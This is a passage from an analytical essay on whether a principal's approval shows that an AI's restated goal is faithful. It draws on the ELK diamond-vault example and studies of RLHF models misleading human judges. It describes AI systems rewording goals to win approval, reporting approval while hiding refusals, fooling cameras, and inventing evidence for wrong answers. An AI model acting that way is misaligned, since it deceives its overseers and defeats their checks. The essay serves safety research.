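| People checking robot rules (Hurley and colleagues) | 65% | 35% | 1.9 | 65% |
| People checking an agent, log only (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 92% | 46% | 2.0 | 67% |
| People checking an agent, with lists (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 100% | 46% | 2.2 | 69% |
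| Automated judge (*FaithSieve*) | 91% | 65% | 1.4 | 58% |

The rows come from different tasks, and some rest on very few cases, so they can't be used to rank the judges. But none of the ratios is much above 2. The people with the lists approved every right answer, but their approval was weak evidence because they also approved nearly half of the wrong ones. A judge who approves 74 percent of faithful translations would have to approve fewer than 4 percent of unfaithful ones for one approval to raise the probability that a translation is faithful from 50 to 95 percent. Designers who want approvals to be stronger evidence should therefore work mainly on helping people notice errors in translations.

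The probability beforehand is also hard to estimate. Some rough figures come from formal mathematics, where experts can check restatements carefully. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19 percent of a leading AI system's restatements of graduate-level claims changed their meaning. The changes can be small. For example, one theorem is that, under certain conditions, a function has a highest point. Swapping two phrases in a restatement can reduce this to the claim that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself.

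If 81 percent of an AI's translations were faithful and its principal judged them as well as the programmers did, about 86 percent of the approved translations would be faithful and one in seven would still be wrong. Human experts also make such errors. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4 percent of the formal statements people wrote for one widely used collection of mathematical problems and in 38.5 percent of those in another. No comparable figures exist for goals that an AI has translated into a new ontology, and there is no obvious reason to expect such translations to be easier.

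### Asking more people

If one approval is weak evidence, the AI could ask several people. When their judgments are independent, we can multiply the likelihood ratios. With the programmers' rates, seven approvals would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 93 percent, and eight would raise it to just over 95 percent, if nobody objected. Each rejection would cancel about 1.7 approvals.

The chance that all eight people would approve a faithful translation is 0.74⁸, or about 9 percent, so an AI that needed unanimous approval to proceed would have to abandon most of its faithful translations. Requiring unanimity works only because the chance that all eight would approve an unfaithful translation is much smaller, at 0.51⁸, or about 0.5 percent.

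That figure assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, and the programmers clearly did not. The false approval rate of 51 percent is an average over some assertions that fooled nearly everyone and others that fooled few people. For the function that finds shared items, 90 percent accepted the wrong assertion and 92 percent accepted the right one. Only a dozen or so people judged each version, so the exact rates are uncertain. At rates like these, eight unanimous approvals would raise a probability of 50 percent to only about 55 percent. For another function, which deals with matching brackets, people accepted both the right and the wrong versions just 18 percent of the time, so their approval was again almost no evidence that an assertion was right.

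In the extreme case, everyone would wrongly approve the same 51 percent of unfaithful translations and correctly approve the same 74 percent of faithful ones. The first person's approval would then multiply the odds that a translation is faithful by 1.45, and the other seven people's answers would add nothing because they would always match the first.

Members of a household are likely to share mistakes in this way. If eight people read "hold the mean air temperature at 21 °C or above" on a still day in October, they may all overlook draughts for the same reason. They would also have read the same explanation from the AI, so they would all have missed anything it left out. Asking one owner eight times would be even worse, since the owner would probably remember the previous answer. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who would make different mistakes, such as a heating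 engineer or a relative who always sits by the back door.

### Trying again after a rejection

An AI may also be free to reword a rejected translation and ask again. Suppose it can submit up to five versions that differ in wording but not in meaning, and that the principal approves or rejects each one independently, at the same rates as the programmers. A translation fails only if the principal rejects all five versions, so the chance of eventual approval is 1 − 0.26⁵, or 99.9 percent, for a faithful translation and 1 − 0.49⁵, or 97.2 percent, for an unfaithful one.

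The likelihood ratio for "eventually approved" is therefore about 1.03. Someone who knew only that the principal eventually approved the translation could raise the probability that it is faithful from 50 percent to just 51 percent. The principal would be as careful as before, but the procedure would give almost every translation enough chances to pass.

Keeping a record of the rejections recovers the lost information, though it may not favor the AI. As before, approval of the first version raises the probability from 50 percent to 59 percent. But if the principal rejects the first version and approves the second, the probability falls to about 43 percent, because the rejection is stronger evidence than the approval. If the principal approves only the fifth version, it falls to about 10 percent. An AI that reports "the owner approved this" without mentioning the four refusals would mislead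 everyone who relied on the report, even though the statement is true.

These figures assume that every version has the same meaning. If the AI replaces a rejected translation with a new one that is as likely to be faithful as the first was, the earlier rejections do not count against the new translation, and an approval has its original ratio of 1.45. The new translation may well be more faithful if the principal gives a reason for the rejection. For example, an owner who says "that would let the kitchen freeze" gives the AI information about the original goal.

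But an AI can also learn from rejections how to win approval. If the owner dislikes numbers, the system may replace "21 °C" with "a comfortable temperature throughout" while controlling the heating exactly as before. Each round of this raises the false approval rate. Once the owner approves unfaithful translations as often as faithful ones, even approval at the first attempt is no evidence that a translation is faithful.

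Developers of mathematical software already let programs try repeatedly to satisfy a judge. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined programs that translate mathematical problems into Lean, making up to 128 attempts at each problem. An automated judge put the success rate of one program, Herald, at about 97 percent, while human evaluators put it at 60 to 70 percent.

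## What approval measures when the principal lacks the AI's concepts

The programmers who misjudged assertions could in principle have found every mistake, because each assertion was a line of Python, a language they knew. But an AI with a new ontology may restate a goal using concepts its principal lacks. The principal can then judge only a description of the new goal in familiar words, and reading that description more carefully will not reveal what it leaves out.

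The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, developed a detailed model of this situation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get an AI to report what it has worked out about a situation when they cannot check the report.

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room on a camera but could not operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief. The AI contains a predictor that uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

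Some of those actions are too complicated for people to follow. Such an action might put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or make the camera show a diamond regardless of what is in the room, and the predicted video would look perfect. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find a way to fool them all.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the missing information is already inside the AI. If the predictor correctly expects the camera to keep showing a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, its calculations must somehow represent the tampering. The paper therefore proposes adding a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers,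 and hope that it also answered correctly in harder ones.

### Two reporters with the same record

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the value of the first. Anyone who knows some of the values, such as what the camera shows, can calculate probabilities for the rest. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

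Real minds and real AI systems are messier than this, as Christiano and colleagues accept. They think a training method should at least work in such a simple case. In this case, training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator calculates the values of the human variables from the AI's variables. To locate the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and checks which human category that place belongs to.
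- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and calculates what a human who saw them would conclude.

The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares them in a pair of situations that look identical on camera.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
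|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

If people label only videos they understand, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the labels give no reason to expect one over the other. If people mislabel some videos, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes.

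A reporter translates the AI's model of the world into human terms, and goal translation moves a human goal into the AI's model, but both need the same map. The direct translator can serve as φ, de Blanc's map from new states to old ones. If the owner's utility function, U, is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, then U∘φ is 1 when the diamond really is there. If the human simulator serves as φ, U∘φ is 1 whenever someone watching the camera would believe the diamond is there. An AI with that second goal has no reason to protect the diamond if it can keep the camera showing a diamond in the vault. Yet the AI could describe either goal to the owner as "Keep the diamond in the vault."

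### From better labels to a missing concept

An obvious remedy is to collect better labels from situations where the people watching are wrong but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious ways to do this.

A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9. The observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of those, and conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator labels the case correctly, so a reporter that copied the observers would get it wrong. But a better simulator could check for all hundred weaknesses and match the operator's labels while still using only human concepts. It would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knew.

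People could therefore try to learn what the AI knows, using AI assistants to speed up their science. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. Even so, explaining may be much harder than predicting. The AI learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors and doesn't require the result to make sense to anyone. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins might be far easier to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If explaining is that much harder, the AI guarding the vault could keep exploiting facts that human science had not yet discovered.

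Alternatively, people could adopt the best model without waiting for an explanation. An AI would search for the changes to the human Bayes net that most improved its predictions, and people would use the new net, with help, to label videos. They would want the search to add a theory of transistors and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best net contains neither concept. People could then use it to predict videos very well, but not to learn about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

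According to a footnote, the new net might keep the old variables but change what they mean, which would be worse if nobody noticed. This case is more serious for a principal who has to approve a goal, because an owner who reads "diamond" in the restated goal will probably assume that it still means diamond, whereas the word's absence would prompt questions.

Philosophers usually illustrate mismatches between human and AI concepts with physics, as when an AI describes vibrating strings where humans describe particles. Christiano and colleagues think the problem is unlikely to take this form. An AI might instead predict how a society will change from principles about how ideas spread, without ever mentioning individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy for people to describe as a higher or lower level of the same picture.

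These counterexamples all describe possible failures. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the AI thinks, so they reject any method for which they can describe one coherent failure. Their argument shows that a good record on checkable questions does not guarantee a direct translator, but it does not establish how often training would produce a human simulator.

### Whether the right translation would be obvious

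Christiano and colleagues see some hope even after an ontology mismatch. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program and enough computing power to run it. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But with the program, we could watch it produce a video of people walking around and look for the parts responsible. When we found the true correspondence between the program and everyday things, our understanding might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years' work.

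Most wrong keys turn a long coded message into gibberish, so a code-breaker who finds a key that produces a readable letter can be almost certain it is right without asking the sender. If most wrong translations of a goal also came out as gibberish, a principal's approval could be strong evidence that a translation is faithful.

Christiano and colleagues want to describe a procedure that a team could carry out, given enough time, to recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive. Without such a description, they think people still face the original problem of not knowing how to get answers about diamonds from a net that predicts well.

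The feeling of understanding cannot replace that procedure, because a human simulator might produce the same feeling. The simulator derives its answers from the owner's way of thinking, so they would agree with one another and with everything the owner could see. The owner might find them more convincing than the direct translator's answers, which sometimes report a theft when the video shows a diamond safe on its pedestal.

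### How a wrong dictionary can make every answer true

Logic provides another reason for doubt, because training a reporter can succeed without connecting its words to the right things. To interpret a set of sentences, a logician assigns an object to each name and a property or relation to each predicate, then checks whether the sentences are true. The people who train a reporter supply the sentences, which are their answers. Training then searches for a way to connect the words in those answers to the AI's variables that makes as many of the answers as possible true.

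Suppose "the diamond" refers to the part of the camera image that looks like a diamond, "the pedestal" to the part that looks like a pedestal, and "on" to being directly above something in the image. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is then true whenever the video shows a diamond on a pedestal. A reporter using this dictionary could report the AI's variables, and every statement would be true by the dictionary's definitions. But the owner means the physical diamond, and could still lose it while the reporter says it is on the pedestal.

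More answers would rule out some dictionaries. One in which "diamond" meant an egg would fail once someone dropped the egg and it broke. But no number of answers would rule out a dictionary that a person or training process had built to agree with whatever the human would say. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under at least one interpretation. Later logicians showed how to build such an interpretation from the language of the sentences. A reporter could similarly work out the human's answer and then choose a reading of the AI's variables that makes it true. When the human is mistaken, this reading fits the answers better than the intended one, which makes the mistaken answers false.

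Two people who translate between their languages can correct each other, but when people interpret a network, they make all the corrections themselves unless they also examine what the network's variables do. A code-breaker can trust a key that produces sense because the key has to apply the same rule to every letter, and few such keys produce sense. If the code-breaker could change a letter's meaning each time it occurred, they could turn the message into any text they liked. A principal's sense that a translation is right is therefore weak evidence unless something besides the principal's satisfaction limits which translations are possible.

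Christiano and colleagues looked for such limits. One option is for training to favor simple reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning while a direct translator needs only a dictionary. But a larger AI may need a longer dictionary, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the direct translator could eventually become more complicated than the human simulator.

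The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It grouped most of the proposals by the counterexamples it had found. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, since the human simulator gives the same answer whether or not a thief has hacked the camera. A simulator could get around this by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers and varying its answers wherever a human would be unsure.

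Another proposal was to require that small changes in the AI's internal state lead to small changes in the answers. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers change little, but the human simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting none. This jump would identify the simulator if similar situations always had similar representations. But an AI might store what it knows as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing the representation.

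### What the principal's concepts leave out

A principal who lacks the AI's concepts judges a translation by how it looks in the principal's own concepts. If the translation that protects the diamond and the one that protects its image come with the same sentence and videos, even a perfectly attentive owner has to give both the same answer, so the likelihood ratio of approval between the two is 1. The owner can still reject many bad translations, such as one that would sell the diamond or leave the door open. Approval is therefore evidence that a restated goal agrees with the original in the situations the principal can recognise, but the worst failures in the vault are the ones the owner cannot recognise.

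The programmers' false approval rate would presumably have fallen if someone had taught them a better way to read assertions. The owner's false approval rate depends on how many unfaithful translations look the same as a faithful one, and nobody can estimate that number from what the owner can see. The rate could also change without warning as the AI learned, even if the owner stayed just as careful.

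A direct translator would not give the principal a false picture, but it could report only what human concepts can express. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. They call this "narrow" elicitation and give several cases that show its limits.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would like the AI to report that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people explain with that word. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should not report miasma, even though the hosts would infer it from the symptoms. The researchers doubt that the concept is clear enough to settle much else. A goal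 such as "keep miasma out of the house" can reasonably be translated in terms of viruses, but hosts who have never heard of viruses might reject that translation and approve a plan to perfume the rooms.

In another case, tiny machines inside Bob's brain influence what he says. If someone asks Bob for a random number and the machines make him say seven, Christiano and colleagues would accept a report that his choice was random, since people have no further explanation of such choices. But if someone asks him for the capital of France and the machines make him say Paris, it would be plainly wrong to report that he said so because he learned it at school, since people do have that explanation for such answers and here it is false.

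An honest report can therefore leave the machines out of the first story. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance this would be safe. People need to know that they are alive, well and free to keep learning, and they can leave questions they do not yet understand to their wiser future selves.

Suppose parents ask an AI to make sure their children make up their own minds, and the AI nudges thousands of apparently random choices towards one religion. Each choice looks random in the parents' concepts, even though those concepts are enough to describe the overall pattern. A reporter could therefore explain the pattern in words the parents would understand, but only if someone thought to ask about it, and the parents would have no reason to ask when they approved the goal.

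### Training an AI to win approval

An AI's unfaithful translation might look good only by accident, but training that rewards approval also favors whatever makes a mistake hard to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in language models that were small even then.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and train the first model to score well with the second. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks, using 250 questions for each.

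In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, once with a reward that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward that imitated the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots.

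In the second task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. They had noticed that people usually relied on a few simple tests, and this reward agreed with the judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

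The false approval rates in the table count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

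After the training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but the judges approved them more often. In the first row, even a judge who approved every correct answer would have had a likelihood ratio of at most 2.4 before the training and 1.5 after it.

The judges' comments help explain the change. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead anyone, but after training, the model that answered questions picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and built consistent arguments on false claims. The programming model wrote code that passed the judges' tests but failed harder ones. Its code was also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

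Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors by examining the model's internal activity. The method they used had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. It did no better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way.

The models had about seven billion parameters, and the figures do not apply to the far more capable systems of 2026. The judges also lacked time rather than concepts. They knew what it meant for an answer to be correct, and they would have caught many of the errors if they had had the whole afternoon. The experiment is still relevant to translated goals because the training exploited the limits of what the judges checked. When a principal lacks a concept, spending more time on the question does not remove that limit.

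### Interpreting approval through the principal's beliefs

If an AI knew what a principal believed when giving approval, it could attribute the approval to the situation the principal had in mind instead of the real one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) investigates when this would reveal what the principal wants. It begins with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and approved. Anyone who knew about their mistake could infer that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

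Lang and Forré assume that a person cares about a fixed set of features and gives each one a weight, positive or negative. Let ξ be a complete course of events and λ(ξ) the list of how strongly each feature is present in it. If R is the list of weights, the true value of ξ is

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩,

where the brackets mean that we multiply each strength by its weight and add the results. The person sees only an observation, o, and believes that the features have the strengths ε(o). Their feedback is therefore

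G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

A human belief model consists of the features, the two functions λ and ε, and any restrictions on the possible weights. Lang and Forré first suppose that the AI knows this model but not the weights. Each piece of feedback then gives the AI an equation, and it can try to solve these equations for the weights.

One of their examples concerns a person who evaluates code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table uses that person's beliefs and weights chosen here for illustration: −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

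| Program | What the person believes it contains | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | Syntax error 1, validity 1 | 1 |
| B | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | 4 |
| C | Syntax error 3, validity 2 | 0 |
| D | Validity 1 (and a vulnerability that the person misses) | 3 |
| E | Vulnerability 1, validity 1 | −2 |

Suppose the person has judged only A to D. D shows that validity has a weight of 3, and the AI can then work out the weights of syntax errors from A and simplicity from B. But the person has not noticed a vulnerability in any of these programs, so no equation includes the weight of vulnerabilities. It could be −5 or 500. An AI that settled on 500 would fit all the feedback and would put vulnerabilities into its code on purpose.

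Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undecided the ambiguity, and prove that it equals Λ(ker E ∩ V). V is the set of weights that the model allows, E is the function that turns weights into feedback, and ker E contains the weights for which all the feedback would be zero. Adding such weights to the true ones does not change the person's feedback. Λ turns weights into the values of courses of events, so the ambiguity is the set of all differences in value that do not affect the feedback.

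Adding program E removes the ambiguity. The person notices the vulnerability this time and gives the program −2, so the weight must be −5. The AI can then conclude that D, which the person gave 3, is really worth −2 to them, even though they still have not noticed anything wrong with it. Without the belief model, an AI that took the feedback on A to D as a judgment of what those programs actually contain would have concluded that vulnerabilities do not matter.

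A belief model with no ambiguity is "complete". One sufficient condition is that we can write the feature strengths of every possible course of events as a weighted sum of the person's beliefs about the observations. In particular, the person has to detect every relevant bad feature at least sometimes. A vault owner who had caught a few clumsy thieves could therefore help an AI avoid thefts that no human would ever notice. The example depends on the owner already having the concept of theft. If the owner had no concept of a harm, and the harm did not show up in any feature they cared about, there would be no weight for the AI to infer.

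The AI also has to know what people believe, and nobody can write down all the features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore prove that a different model can be used in place of the true one if it "covers" it: for any weights the true model allows, the covering model has weights that produce the same values and the same feedback. If the covering model is also complete, any of its weights that fit the feedback will give the right values. The covering model may have many features that the person lacks. It covers the true model if a single linear map turns its features into the person's and its version of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs.

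A richer model is more likely to cover the true one, but it also leaves more weights to determine. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a four-square grid that a person sees only from below. The person does not care which way up the scene is, but a covering model might treat two mirror-image scenes as different and value pressing the button at 1 in one and −1 in the other. Because the person cannot tell the scenes apart, these values would cancel out in the feedback, and the AI could not rule them out. The ambiguity disappears if the designers also assume that mirror images have equal value.

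Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. To represent the person's beliefs, they would restrict that model to the information the person saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this part of the proposal as speculative and did not test it.

Even if this approach works, feedback alone cannot show that the belief model is right. People might approve of the robot hand because they want it to grasp the ball and think it has, or because they can see that it is in front of the ball and like it there. An AI that chose the wrong explanation could override a sound approval on the grounds that the principal had misunderstood. If the designers asked the principal to approve the belief model as well, the principal would have to judge a description of their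 own blind spots.

### Whether current models use concepts people lack

How much this matters in practice depends on how different an AI's concepts are from ours. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were unsure how different they were. Researchers who looked inside large language models recognised some structures but could not interpret many others. The models might have relied mostly on human concepts that nobody had located yet, or worked partly in ways alien to people. Christiano and colleagues also thought models might become harder to understand as they approached and passed human abilities.

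Lang and Forré cite considerable evidence that language models represent human concepts, and in a fairly simple way. Researchers can often estimate how strongly a concept is present from a weighted sum of the activity of a model's artificial neurons. They have also found many features that people can interpret by using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break this activity into separate features. Other researchers have sometimes detected from a model's internal activity that a statement was false even when the model's output presented it as true.

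These findings are encouraging for anyone trying to build a direct translator, because they suggest that part of the mapping from the model's concepts to human ones is simple. They provide much less evidence about concepts that people lack, because a search for features people can interpret does not reveal what else the model represents. Finding a concept such as "diamond" in a model also does not show that the model's restated goal uses it.

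Human concepts inside a model could also make a human simulator easier to build. Lang and Forré mention a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychological experiments. Its internal activity also predicted the brain activity of people doing the same task. A system that represents people so well has much of what it needs to predict which translation they would approve.

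## Teaching the principal, and appealing to a better-informed one

A principal who lacks one of the AI's concepts can still be the judge of the restated goal. They might be able to learn the concept and then judge the goal properly. If the concept is too hard, or there is no time to teach it, the AI could try to work out what the principal would say if they understood it.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

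The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, and tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

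AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Before it moves, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as another list of numbers, v, that separates the preferred continuation from a worse one. At each step t, they require that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ comes from the worse one, and the dot means that we multiply matching numbers and add the results. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality points the other way. Among the lists that meet these conditions, they choose the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of them at zero.

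This produced many candidate concepts. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores are anonymous.

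| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. This weakened the defences around the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for that concept to solving two.

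Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. One concept that was not taught successfully involved valuing space on the board more than captured pieces. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, that a grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before the lesson and missed one afterwards.

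The study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped rule this out. The experiment on the earlier version of AlphaZero included such a comparison, and training on random positions helped that version much less than training on examples of a concept.

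Schut and colleagues could not confidently put the concepts into words either. They admit that it may not be clear what two of their example puzzles have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody could define. That need not disqualify them as judges, since a homeowner can use "warm" correctly without defining it.

### Why chess had an answer key

Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero and the grandmasters both play to win, and AlphaZero is better at it. A grandmaster who doubted one of its moves could also test it against a strong chess program.

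A restated goal has no such answer key. A winter of the heating system's records will show how well it kept the air at 21 °C, but not whether that is what the owner meant. A more capable system would control the temperature better, but it would not be a better authority on the owner's request.

Even in chess, the players' goals differed somewhat from the program's objective. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and gives no weight to how long a game lasts. Human players get tired, and may choose a slightly worse move that is more likely to confuse their opponent. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, which counted as a wrong answer. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies, but a player might also have understood the move and thought it a poor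 choice against a human.

A principal's rejection of a restated goal gives the AI valuable information only if the principal understood the new concept, so it is essential to tell disagreement from confusion. A test of understanding should therefore have the principal predict what the AI would do under the restated goal before saying whether they approve of it.

### What a test of understanding would have to show

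We could give a principal Carnap's test of understanding by describing situations and asking the principal to predict the AI's verdicts under its restated goal.

The test should concentrate on cases where the new concept differs from the nearest one the principal already has, and it should not reuse cases from the lesson. Suppose a test describes 100 evenings, and on 90 of them the house is warm in the everyday sense exactly when its mean air temperature is at least 21 °C. An owner who has learned nothing about the new goal, and answers by imagining how the house would feel, will score 90 percent. Only the other ten evenings show whether the owner has grasped the difference.

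The answers should come from what the AI does, perhaps in a simulated house, not from its explanation of its goal. If the answers came from an explanation that left out draughts, the owner could get full marks by memorising an incomplete account.

The principal must also remember the old goal, so it would be wise to record their verdicts on a range of situations before the lesson and keep them for comparison.

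A principal who passed such a test would be a much better judge than the programmers who approved half of the incorrect assertions. It is less clear how to get people to that level, since Hurley and colleagues' participants hardly improved when they worked through examples of their own. The test can also include only situations that someone knows how to describe. The AI guarding the vault might care about the image of the diamond rather than the diamond itself. If nobody can tell when a thief has hacked the camera, the owner could predict the AI's verdicts in every test case without discovering that it cares about the image.

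### New words for machine concepts

The concepts that Schut and colleagues found have no names, which makes them hard to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts, just as chess players coined "fork" and "pin". They argue that new words also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers who find something in a network that resembles the human concept of sentiment, and call it "sentiment", will tend to assume the two are the same. A new name reminds them that the concepts may differ. This would help the owner of the vault, who might not question the word "diamond" in a restated goal but would probably ask about "diamond-M".

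Hewitt and colleagues also have a method for adding a word to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They use the new word in prompts and adjust only its numbers until the model responds in the desired way.

Researchers trained a new word to stand for one model's own idea of a good answer. They had Gemma, a language model from Google, write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused on safety grounds. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2, a modest difference. But people can still learn something about Gemma's standards from the refusal, because Gemma often gave refusals its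 lowest scores.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a name for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They also say that new words don't settle whether an explanation truly reflects a model's concepts.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma seven new words for simple concepts such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then asked the model what each word meant, put its description into the prompt in place of the word, and checked whether its behavior stayed the same. On average, the words moved the model's behavior 92 percent of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. The descriptions moved it 83 percent of the way, and the best one-word synonyms only 39 percent. But for a word that made the model say "like" more often, the description achieved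 less than a third of the effect.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers, though no English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to four. They call such words machine-only synonyms.

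A description can be accurate, in that it has the right effect on a model, and still teach a person nothing. A principal needs a description that works on people, and only a test on people can show that it does. The researchers also chose the seven concepts themselves, so they could see when a description was odd. They couldn't make that check if a model described a concept that nobody had.

### What a fully informed principal would want

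Some concepts may be too hard for anyone to learn in time. The AI might then ask what the principal would approve if fully informed. Philosophers have used this idea as a theory of what the principal's words mean, but it is best known as an account of what is good for a person.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant facts. He proposed replacing the vague word "good" with a clearer concept based on rational desire, much as Carnap would have.

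In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treats the informed person as an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want them to want it in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear fluids instead.

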